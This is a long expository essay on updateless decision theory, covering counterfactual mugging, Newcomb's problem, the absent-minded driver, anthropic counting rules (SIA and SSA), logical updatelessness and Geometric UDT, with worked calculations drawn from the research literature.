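In Dai's version of the problem, Omega asks the real agent for money if the coin lands heads, and runs a simulation only if it lands tails. Exactly one agent therefore faces the request either way. Suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to be the real one or the simulation. If it is real, paying loses $100. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. On average, paying is worth

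½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

UDT calculates this gain from the prior, but here a CDT agent gets it by considering what its act might cause. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay only if they assign zero probability to being inside Omega's simulation.

The odds don't have to be even for the agent to pay. If Omega runs the simulation however the coin lands, the agent can face the request in three situations: real after heads, simulated after heads, and simulated after tails. An agent that considers these equally likely values paying at ⅓ × (−$100) + ⅓ × $0 + ⅓ × $10,000 = $3,300, so it still pays.

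The same reasoning works for Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a CDT agent with a 50% chance of being the predictor's simulation values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing. It also works when both boxes are transparent, if the predictor simulates an agent looking at a full box. An agent that plans to take both boxes can then see a full box only in the simulation. If it sees one, it should conclude that it is the simulation, abandon its plan, and leave the $1,000 so that the predictor fills the real box.

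This result requires the agent to be certain only of how things look, as under Demski's subjective-state calibration. The agent must also care about the real agent's money even if it is itself a simulation. A selfish agent might not, as Dai pointed out about Bomb.

### The absent-minded driver

Self-locating beliefs also matter when there is no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced an example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, in which a driver sitting in a bar plans his trip home. He can't tell the two highway exits on his route apart, and he won't remember passing the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and leaving at the second, which leads home, is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1.

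If the driver can't randomize, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1, because a plan to leave always takes him off at the first exit, which is worth 0. But when he reaches an exit, he knows he could be at either one. If he gives each a probability of ½, leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

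He can do better by leaving some of the time at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he follows this plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. If he uses these frequencies as his probabilities, his options compare as follows.

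| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 2, because he then leaves at the second with probability 1/3, for a payoff of 4, and otherwise reaches the motel, for a payoff of 1. Overall, exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A policy is called *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it.

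This calculation holds his choice at the other exit fixed. Aumann, Hart and Perry concluded in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a one-off when he will soon face an identical situation. If he assumes instead that his decision now will also apply at any later exit, the one plan he would keep is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

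A UDT agent doesn't need to settle this. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, writes the trip as a program that gives the agent's algorithm a random input at each exit. The algorithm computes that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the inputs, and does so. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. Carrying out the best plan also works for a driver who can't randomize, even though no plan is ratifiable for him. If he plans to continue, he prefers to leave. If he plans to leave, he knows he is at the first exit and prefers to continue.

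### Two ways to count

The driver's 3/5 comes from the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Under SIA, an agent reasons as if it were a random pick from all the observers it might be, so a possible world gains probability in proportion to how many such observers it contains. The main alternative is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which the agent keeps each world's original probability and divides it among the observers in that world.

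The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of heads when she wakes is 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it remains 1/2, and each of the two wakings after tails has a probability of 1/4.

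Under SSA, the driver's possible worlds are whole trips. With p = 2/3, a third of his trips end at the first exit. The other two thirds include both exits, so each exit gets half of that probability. The probability that he is at the first exit is then 2/3 instead of 3/5, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and leaving worth 4/3. A CDT driver who counts this way will therefore abandon the best plan.

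An EDT driver has the opposite problem. He treats his choice at one exit as evidence of his choice at the other, so he already accounts for both when he evaluates an action. If he also uses SIA, he double-counts trips that reach both exits, though each trip has only one payoff. One of Dai's readers, pengvado, found that such a driver would continue with a probability of about 0.53. With SSA, he counts each trip once and continues with a probability of 2/3.

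| Decision theory | Counting rule | Chance of continuing | Value of this plan from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | SIA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT | SSA | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT | SIA | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT | SSA | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Two of the four combinations reach the plan UDT recommends. "Updating properly" must therefore mean using the counting rule that suits the agent's decision theory, unless there is an independent reason to prefer one rule.

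### Why the best plan passes

CDT and SIA agree with the best plan for a reason that extends well beyond this example. A driver who continues with probability p reaches the first exit once per trip and the second p times on average. Under SIA, their probabilities are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Continuing instead of leaving gains 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, so its average advantage is

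[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², or how quickly the value of the plan rises as p increases. The denominator is the expected number of exits he reaches. It is always positive, so it doesn't affect which act looks better. At p = 2/3 the slope is zero and the driver is indifferent. If the best plan were to continue every time, the slope at p = 1 could be positive, but he couldn't raise p any further.

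Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal strategy passes this test in any finite problem where one agent may face the same situation more than once without knowing it. The same mathematics applies to simulations that share the agent's observations, since the agent can't tell which occasion it is facing.

The converse is false, since a plan can pass this test without being the best one. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and driving past both pays 2. The best plan is to keep driving. But a driver who plans to leave at every exit knows he must be at the first, and expects that if he continued he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. A plan to continue with probability ¼ also passes, because the slope of the expected payoff is zero there, but it is the worst plan, worth 0.875. When an agent takes the rest of his plan as given, each act can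 be a best response even if the plan is bad. UDT compares whole plans, so it picks the one worth 2. An updating agent needs some further way to choose among the plans that pass.

### Predictors that are not exact copies

Most predictors don't run perfect copies of the people they study. Cooper and colleagues examine problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. They describe each dependence with a function that maps the agent's probabilities of choosing each act to the predictor's or twin's probabilities of choosing each of its own. They ask whether some set of self-locating beliefs would make the ex ante best policy acceptable to a CDT agent.

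One can model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess at random. There is one agent if it guesses and two if it simulates, as in Sleeping Beauty. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA. With the usual sums, a CDT agent takes one box under either assumption. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be the better policy, worth $750,000 on average against $650,000, but only an agent using SIA would choose it. That agent values causing the predictor to fill the opaque box at 1/3 × $1,000,000, or about $333,000, which exceeds the 2/3 × $400,000, or about $267,000, that it expects to lose by leaving the transparent box. For an agent using SSA, the figures are $250,000 and $300,000, so it takes both boxes.

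Cooper and colleagues prove that in two kinds of problem, the best policy is always one that a CDT agent can accept. In a third kind, they prove that it is a limit of acceptable policies.

- **The dependence works like a simulation.** Someone could reproduce it exactly by sampling the agent's act some fixed number of times and responding to the results. Mathematically, the function must be a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients.
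- **The dependence is continuous.** Small changes in the agent's policy never make the other party's behavior jump. One can then approximate the problem with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies acceptable in the approximations approaches the best policies in the original.
- **The dependence is differentiable.** It has a well-defined slope at every policy. The agent can then do without a simulation model and assign its beliefs directly, giving more weight to parts of the world that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy.

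One example involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her behavior resembles Dorothea's but is less decisive. Each time, she acts as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations in total, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being one of them. Three policies pass the test: never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08 to Dorothea; cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The third is the best policy available, and the second is the worst.

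The results have limits. In some problems with discontinuous dependence, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise. Cooper and colleagues also show that their results fail unless everyone randomizes independently on each occasion once the policies are fixed.

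A more basic difficulty is that the agent may have no reason to think it could be inside the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that it should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, even if the predictor simulates nobody. But suppose twins are alike except that one wears black shoes and the other white, so each can see which twin she is. A CDT agent who believes what she sees defects. To cooperate, the twin in black shoes would have to give some probability to being the twin in white, and to care about the black-shoed twin's payoff even if she is the one in white. With the payoffs used earlier, a probability of ½ makes cooperating worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ more than defecting. That probability produces the desired choice, but it is hard to see it as a belief about which twin she is.

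The beliefs also aren't unique. If three simulations can reproduce a dependence, so can four, with the predictor ignoring one of them. The extra simulation changes the agent's probability of being simulated but not which policies pass the test. The agent can count the simulations if the predictor really runs them, but otherwise no fact determines how many it should assume. In that case, the probabilities seem to be a device for getting CDT to recommend a policy chosen on other grounds.

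The simulation argument therefore reduces the number of cases in which UDT and model-based consequentialism conflict, but the two still conflict for agents who know they are real.

### Probabilities as preferences

Updateless theories explain differently why both counting rules can seem right. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017), researchers offer Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She decides how much to pay for it without assigning any probability to being in a particular waking. She uses only the ½ chance of each side, the fact that she will make the same choice at each waking, and what she cares about.

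Suppose she wants the highest total winnings and pays £x per coupon. She loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, so the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

She should buy for any price below 67p, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If she instead cares about the average over her wakings, the tails term is 1 − x. Buying is then worth ½ − x, and she should pay up to 50p, as if tails had a probability of ½. SIA and SSA thus correspond to two ways of valuing one's copies. An agent makes the same bets whether it doubles the probability of tails or doubles what is at stake on tails.

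SSA gives different answers depending on which observers the agent includes in its *reference class*, the group it regards itself as drawn from. This seemingly arbitrary choice also has a counterpart in Beauty's values. If she cares about average welfare in a larger population, the price she should pay rises with that population's size, from 50p towards 67p.

Armstrong applies the same method to an objection to SIA by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose physicists don't know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. A "presumptuous philosopher" who uses SIA concludes, before any experiment, that the larger universe is almost certainly real. This seems absurd as a belief, but how the philosopher should bet depends on what he values. If he is selfish, he should bet at even odds, since other people's winnings don't matter to him. If he wants the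 highest total winnings, he should accept enormous odds, because in the larger universe a vast number of philosophers would win the same bet.

Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as a version of UDT for problems like these. It also covers agents who aren't identical. If an assumption about how their choices are connected would become true if they all adopted it, they adopt it. For selfish agents, the answer depends on the definition of selfishness. An agent that cares about a particular body bets in line with SIA, while one that cares about whoever is psychologically continuous with it bets in line with SSA.

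Dai's approach suggests the same conclusion. An updateless agent does not need the probability that it is at the first exit, although Dai admitted in the comments that this makes UDT seem unsatisfying as an account of what the agent should believe. Dai has also considered the broader idea that probabilities measure how much an agent cares about different possible worlds. On that view, it makes little sense to ask which counting rule is true.

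Armstrong's calculations show that bets alone can't reveal an agent's self-locating beliefs, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same bets. The calculations leave open whether any such beliefs are correct, and Beauty can still wonder whether it is Monday when she has no bet to make.

### Updating without matching the plan

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) keeps the beliefs that result from anthropic updating and gives up the aim of matching the best policy. Anthropic updating means changing one's view of the world in response to information about who or where one is. The paper defends SIA and a version of SSA with a wide reference class, even though both can lead an EDT agent into losses it could have foreseen.

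The philosopher R. A. Briggs designed a pair of bets to show this. In a version with round numbers, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that pays $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. The first bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, an EDT agent using SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to make the same choice at both wakings. She therefore values the second bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67, and accepts it. Together, the bets lose her $2 whichever way the coin lands. A CDT agent using SIA counts only the $6 from the present waking and refuses the second bet.

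DiGiovanni replies, in line with time-slice rationality, that Beauty should, if she can, commit on Sunday to refusing the second bet, and otherwise act on what she believes when she wakes. This reply will persuade only people who already deny that an agent should act on an earlier perspective.

DiGiovanni's more distinctive argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on decision theory. If SIA suits CDT and SSA suits EDT, someone unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust their beliefs about a coin to match their views about rational choice and how much they care about other people. DiGiovanni instead bases the counting rules on how likely a person was to exist in a world like this and, if they existed, how likely they were to see what they see. SIA follows if a person is more likely to exist when there are more observers and was equally likely to be any of them. A reader objected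 that DiGiovanni gives no reason to accept the second assumption. One could hold instead that a person was always going to be the particular observer they are.

Refusing to update on such information can also lead an agent to depart from the best policy. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, ten people close their eyes and God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that, to use round numbers, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who sees that they have a red jacket but doesn't update still gives heads a probability of ½, values the bet at $2 and accepts. But before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. A person who updates using SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11, values the bet at about −$0.45 and refuses,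 as the best policy requires. Whether a counting rule leads to the best policy therefore depends on the agent's values as well as its decision theory.

In the comments, Dai also worried that agents that expect their later selves to update, or to care only about themselves, will often want to change those selves to prevent this. Most agents that ever exist may therefore descend from ones that gave up updating, and it would be strange if the correct way to form beliefs were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and that someone with no such predecessor has no reason to copy them. Dai suggested that updating might be right for people whose values refer to themselves, but was unsure whether people ought to have such values.

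## Which prior, and when to stop relying on it

An updateless agent never revises the prior it uses to judge policies. If that prior gives a lot of weight to something false, the agent can discover the mistake and still keep acting on it. In counterfactual mugging, the problem description supplies the prior by saying that the coin is fair. In real situations, an agent has to get its prior another way, and nobody has settled how much the agent should know before it stops revising that prior.

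### A digit of pi instead of a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces Omega's coin, which could have landed either way, with a fact that could not have been different. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would hand over $100 if the digit were even.

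Before calculating the digit, an agent can reasonably give odd and even a probability of ½ each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 on average, as with the coin. But once the agent has done the calculation, it knows that an odd digit is logically impossible. An agent that pays anyway is *logically updateless*, meaning it evaluates policies by the probabilities it gave to mathematical facts before working them out.

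Whether the agent faces this dilemma depends on how Omega makes its forecast. If Omega runs the agent's program unaltered, the program calculates the true digit in that run too. The agent can then plan to pay only if it finds that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the money, the agent refuses, and it loses nothing. If the digit is odd, the program pays when Omega runs it, so Omega sends the $10,000. Nesov's Omega instead finds the step in the program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with its opposite, and runs the altered program. When the digit is odd, an agent that pays only for odd digits therefore refuses in Omega's run and doesn't get the $10,000.

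In the comments, Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega's request depended on whether 0 is even. Dai thought there was no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on Omega's code. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. Dai also suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require believing that mathematics could have been different. If Omega alters programs and runs them, an agent that calculates "even" can't be sure that its own code is intact, so it doesn't know the digit. Like the simulation argument, this works only if the agent might be inside the prediction.

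*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying that doesn't rely on such doubts. An AI has to write a program that will later meet Omega. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Paying is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. The program has to pay even if, when it meets Omega, the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program would rather refuse, the AI has a reason to bind it in advance.

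One reader noted that this depends on what the AI knows when it writes the program. An AI that already knows 1 = 1 has no reason to write a program that pays because 1 = 1. This answers Dai's question about 0, since no sensible designer would have been unsure about it. However, this answer makes the right choice depend on how ignorant the designer was.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, accepts this consequence. It suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who could not calculate certain things. Such an agent would pay in the pi mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. If a correct answer wins $100 and a wrong one wins nothing, guessing is worth $50 on average and calculating is worth $100. The agent's winnings when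 the digit is odd don't depend on what it would answer if the digit were even, so the best policy is to use the calculation, just as the walker uses the weather forecast.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

An agent has to think before it can choose a policy, and while it thinks, it may learn things it would have been better off not using. As a practical compromise, Demski (2017) proposes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the agent choose its policy using the early results of a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved and improves them as it runs. The inductor then keeps running, and the policy specifies what to do with its later results.

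Suppose the agent can perform about a million steps of computation, and Omega's digit takes 500 steps to calculate. If the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, it knows the digit is even and refuses to pay. If it chooses after 20 steps, it doesn't know the digit and chooses a policy of paying. But after 20 steps, its beliefs about everything else are also likely to be poor, including its beliefs about which policies are good.

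Timing also matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. If the agent works out the prediction before choosing a policy, it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't repeat the agent's whole calculation, but it can foresee that choice, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead settles on one-boxing while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, the agent gets the million.

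Demski's proposal doesn't specify when the agent should choose its policy. Martín Soto, a researcher who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues in the comments that no general rule could. The agent has to choose after it has learned enough but before it has learned too much. To find that moment, it would have to know which facts to ignore, and it can find that out only by thinking about them, unless it happened to start with the right prior. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to choose the policy. Soto replied that extra stages give more protection from harmful facts but leave more of the decision to a stage at which the agent knows very little.

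Soto's argument doesn't apply to an agent that can foresee how it will use each fact. If the only other use for the digit were to answer a quiz question, the agent could plan to calculate it for the quiz, forget it afterwards, and pay Omega. But an agent generally doesn't know in advance how it will use a mathematical fact. Soto concludes that people should study which facts are safe to learn in their actual circumstances and stop looking for a rule that works for every prior.

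A simple alternative would be to stay updateless about coin flips but update on the results of calculations. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) leans this way, because updatelessness still seems wise for ordinary facts but doesn't seem to make sense for logical ones. But Demski is uncomfortable with a sharp division, and an example from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows why. Someone locks a fact about the world in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. An agent that solves the problem can open the safe, so not knowing the answer is much the same as not knowing the contents.

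In practice, however, an agent can decide in advance how to respond to heads and to tails because it understands both, but it can't list everything that a better mathematician might discover. It therefore has to hand control to a later self that it doesn't fully understand. *Doubts about Updatelessness* cites the pi mugging as a reason to doubt that complete updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial kind that policy selection provides.

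### Paying every week for the same coin

In 2024, Demski described a version of counterfactual mugging that raises similar doubts without any mathematics. The coin lands heads, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after heads.

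The prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of ½, so each week's payment adds $4,950 to the policy's expected value, before any discount for the future. A strictly updateless agent therefore never stops paying. After 50 years it has paid $260,000, and it would have received $26 million if the coin had landed the other way at the start.

Some readers were happy to pay. One correctly pointed out that the case is equivalent to a single mugging in which Omega asks for payment in installments. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition behind it. Repetition adds no new objection to paying, but it shows that under UDT the agent may never treat the coin as settled. More evidence wouldn't help, because the agent has known since the first week how the coin landed.

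Demski came to prefer another example, in which the agent might have been born in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like Omega's. Let w be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth (1 − w) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth w × R. If R is $10 billion, refusing is better even if w is one in a million.

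This has the same form as the earlier case of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Demski argues that an agent can't easily avoid such possibilities, because it needs a broad prior to learn what its world is like, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. An agent that updates can ignore Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth. A UDT agent sees this too, but the lizards reward it for its policy on Earth, so the knowledge doesn't reduce their influence.

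Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An ordinary agent might also start out nearly certain that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that strange priors can mislead any agent, but thought the lizards were harder to deal with. The claim about apples and the afterlife is about the agent's own world, so evidence about that world can count against it. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards an act, there might be one that punishes it, so they would cancel out. Demski doubted they would cancel exactly, but withdrew the claim that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn. Demski instead claimed that such an agent would often respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own.

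One remedy, which Demski calls *eventual learning*, is to update the prior slowly. At any time, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep moving forward without limit. In the weekly mugging, an agent that always uses its beliefs from a year ago pays for 52 weeks and then stops, because its year-old beliefs then include the result of the toss. It loses $5,200 on heads and gains $520,000 on tails. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent's year-old beliefs never include the current toss, so it pays every time.

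Eventual learning gives up dynamic consistency. Before the toss, the agent would pay for a contract that forced it to continue after the first year. Demski replies that UDT agents might also want to change how they decide. An agent with a broad prior knows so little that it might rewrite itself by mistake, and in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would keep their decision procedure. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched results of this kind for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

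Such results assume that an agent's later decisions have the same logical connections as its earlier ones. One reader argued that they may not. A person who programs an AI probably thinks much like other people, while the AI, a thousand years later, may think more like other advanced AIs. The person might therefore not want the AI to choose based on the connections that UDT would give its decisions at that later time. Demski replied that one can assume such differences away, as UDT usually does, but agreed that a theory that doesn't need the assumption would be better.

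### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent's prior may leave out a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if both "dare" by driving on, they crash.

In their version, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice would dare even after seeing him dare, and dares otherwise. A "crazy" predictor always dares. The table gives Alice's utility, where p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

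| Alice's response if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Daring is the better policy if p is less than 1/10. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. It occurs to her that he might be crazy only after she sees him dare.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had from the start if it had thought of that possibility, then follows the policy that is best by that prior. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of ½, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

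This is different from conditioning on what she has seen. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and she still dares, even though she can be sure that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it thinks of something new but remains updateless about possibilities it has already considered.

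Open-mindedness also lets others manipulate the agent. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he can dare in order to give her the idea. She then loses 1 against him, whereas a closed-minded agent would lose nothing. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. When p is ½, this unexploitable policy is worth −5, compared with −1 for swerving. They show that in general no agent can both avoid exploitation and always follow the best policy according to its revised prior, and they prefer the latter.

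An agent that revises its prior still needs a way to choose the new one. One proposal, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when the agent adds a new one. Macé and colleagues cite objections by the philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who argue that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A complete procedure would produce a prior for any set of possibilities, for example by treating them equally or favoring simpler ones, but it would often take too much computation.

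Thinking of new possibilities doesn't help in the weekly mugging, since the agent understood from the start that the coin could land either way. Demski therefore extends the idea to uncertainty about which prior is correct. If we programmed a superintelligent AI to act on the human prior without knowing which of two candidates that was, and one of them would lead to disaster, we would want the AI to find out which is right and use it rather than average the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse.

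A reader replied that ordinary UDT already allows this. Suppose one envelope holds $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. Opening one at random loses $4,950 on average, and opening neither gains nothing, so the best policy according to the prior is to do the calculation and open the right envelope for $100. The reply is correct as long as each possibility concerns only its own branch, as in the umbrella example. Demski answered that some possibilities involve other branches too.

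### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) explains this answer with an AI that doesn't know what people value. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will learn which is true soon after it is switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

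In the simple case, each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens if that hypothesis is true. But people might also care about what would have happened otherwise. For example, they might value puppies even in a detailed simulation of the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbors*. The table shows the average value of each policy under the AI's prior.

| Policy | Hypotheses concern only their own world | Hypotheses concern both worlds equally |
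|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the simple case, an AI that follows UDT learns what people value and provides it. With nosy neighbors, it makes rainbows whatever it learns, because rainbows are worth slightly more. If people value puppies, the rainbows are worthless to them, even though the AI knew what they wanted.

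Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. First, the agent divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each hypothesis. Then it works out what an ordinary updating agent would do and uses this as a fallback. Finally, it looks for a policy that improves on the fallback for every hypothesis, using a rule from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the hypotheses' gains together and picks the policy with the largest product:

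maximize Π [EU(policy, given H) − EU(fallback, given H)],

where Π means that the agent multiplies the terms for all the hypotheses H. As a reader pointed out, two large losses would also have a positive product, so the agent must exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

In the nosy case, the fallback scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows would score 0 and 200. Any change that raises one score lowers the other, so no trade between the hypotheses is possible, and the AI makes what people value.

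Such bargaining produces a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another. A Pareto-optimal policy always maximizes expected utility under some prior. In this example, a prior that gives puppies a probability of 10/19 (about 53%) makes puppies and rainbows equally valuable, so making what people value is as good as any other policy. Geometric UDT is therefore still UDT, but it uses a "fair" prior instead of the agent's actual one.

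How much the agent learns from a fact depends on how it groups the worlds. If it puts them all in one group, it has only one gain to maximize and follows plain UDT, which pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. If it puts each world in its own group, paying would leave the heads world $100 worse off than the fallback, so it refuses, as an updating agent would. If it groups worlds only by what people value, it can learn their values and still pay Omega.

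Even the finest division gives the same answer as updating only when no bargain leaves the agent better off in every world. Suppose a second predictor makes the opposite offer, asking for $100 after tails and paying $10,000 after heads. An updating agent refuses both predictors and gets nothing. A policy of paying both gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so Geometric UDT recommends it however finely the agent divides the worlds.

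Demski acknowledges that the method fails if the hypotheses include exact opposites. Any gain for a hypothesis that values puppies is a loss for one that hates them, so at least one of the two gains is always zero or less. The product of the gains is then zero, even for policies that would benefit every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no improvement on the fallback is possible. Demski suggests that the agent might then bargain only on behalf of a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the right one.

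The LessWrong user cousin_it objected to the example, arguing that if people really don't care which world they are in, the AI should make rainbows, since that gets more value by their own estimate. Demski answered that this would be right if a mixture of the two hypotheses fully described what people want. If they have definite values that they can't yet identify, Geometric UDT guarantees that those values are satisfied at least as well as they would be with an updating AI. To provide this guarantee, the AI accepts an average of 95 instead of 100, as measured by the honest prior. Whether it should accept that loss depends on how far it should trust the prior, which is the question the method was meant to settle.

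### How far back the prior should go

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) argues that UDT takes the ideal of consistency too far. It is reasonable to want consistent beliefs, since someone with inconsistent beliefs may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. But a prior that reflects nothing about the world is a set of mistaken beliefs. This normally does little harm, because people with different reasonable priors come to agree as they see more evidence. An updateless agent doesn't benefit from this, because it goes back to its prior however much evidence it has.

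The problem gets worse the further back the prior goes. Some supporters of UDT want the prior to predate the agent, in case someone predicted the agent's behavior when deciding whether to create it. Such a prior would include nothing about the universe except what the agent could establish by pure reason. A later prior, such as one from shortly after the agent's creation, would include some basic facts. But Wyeth asks why the agent wouldn't then just make its commitments at that time. The best answer is that a new agent can't think through every useful commitment at once, so UDT lets it honor them later, as it comes to see their value.

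Wyeth objects most strongly to being updateless about mathematics, since an agent might then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a mathematical fact. Some prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but nobody has found one.

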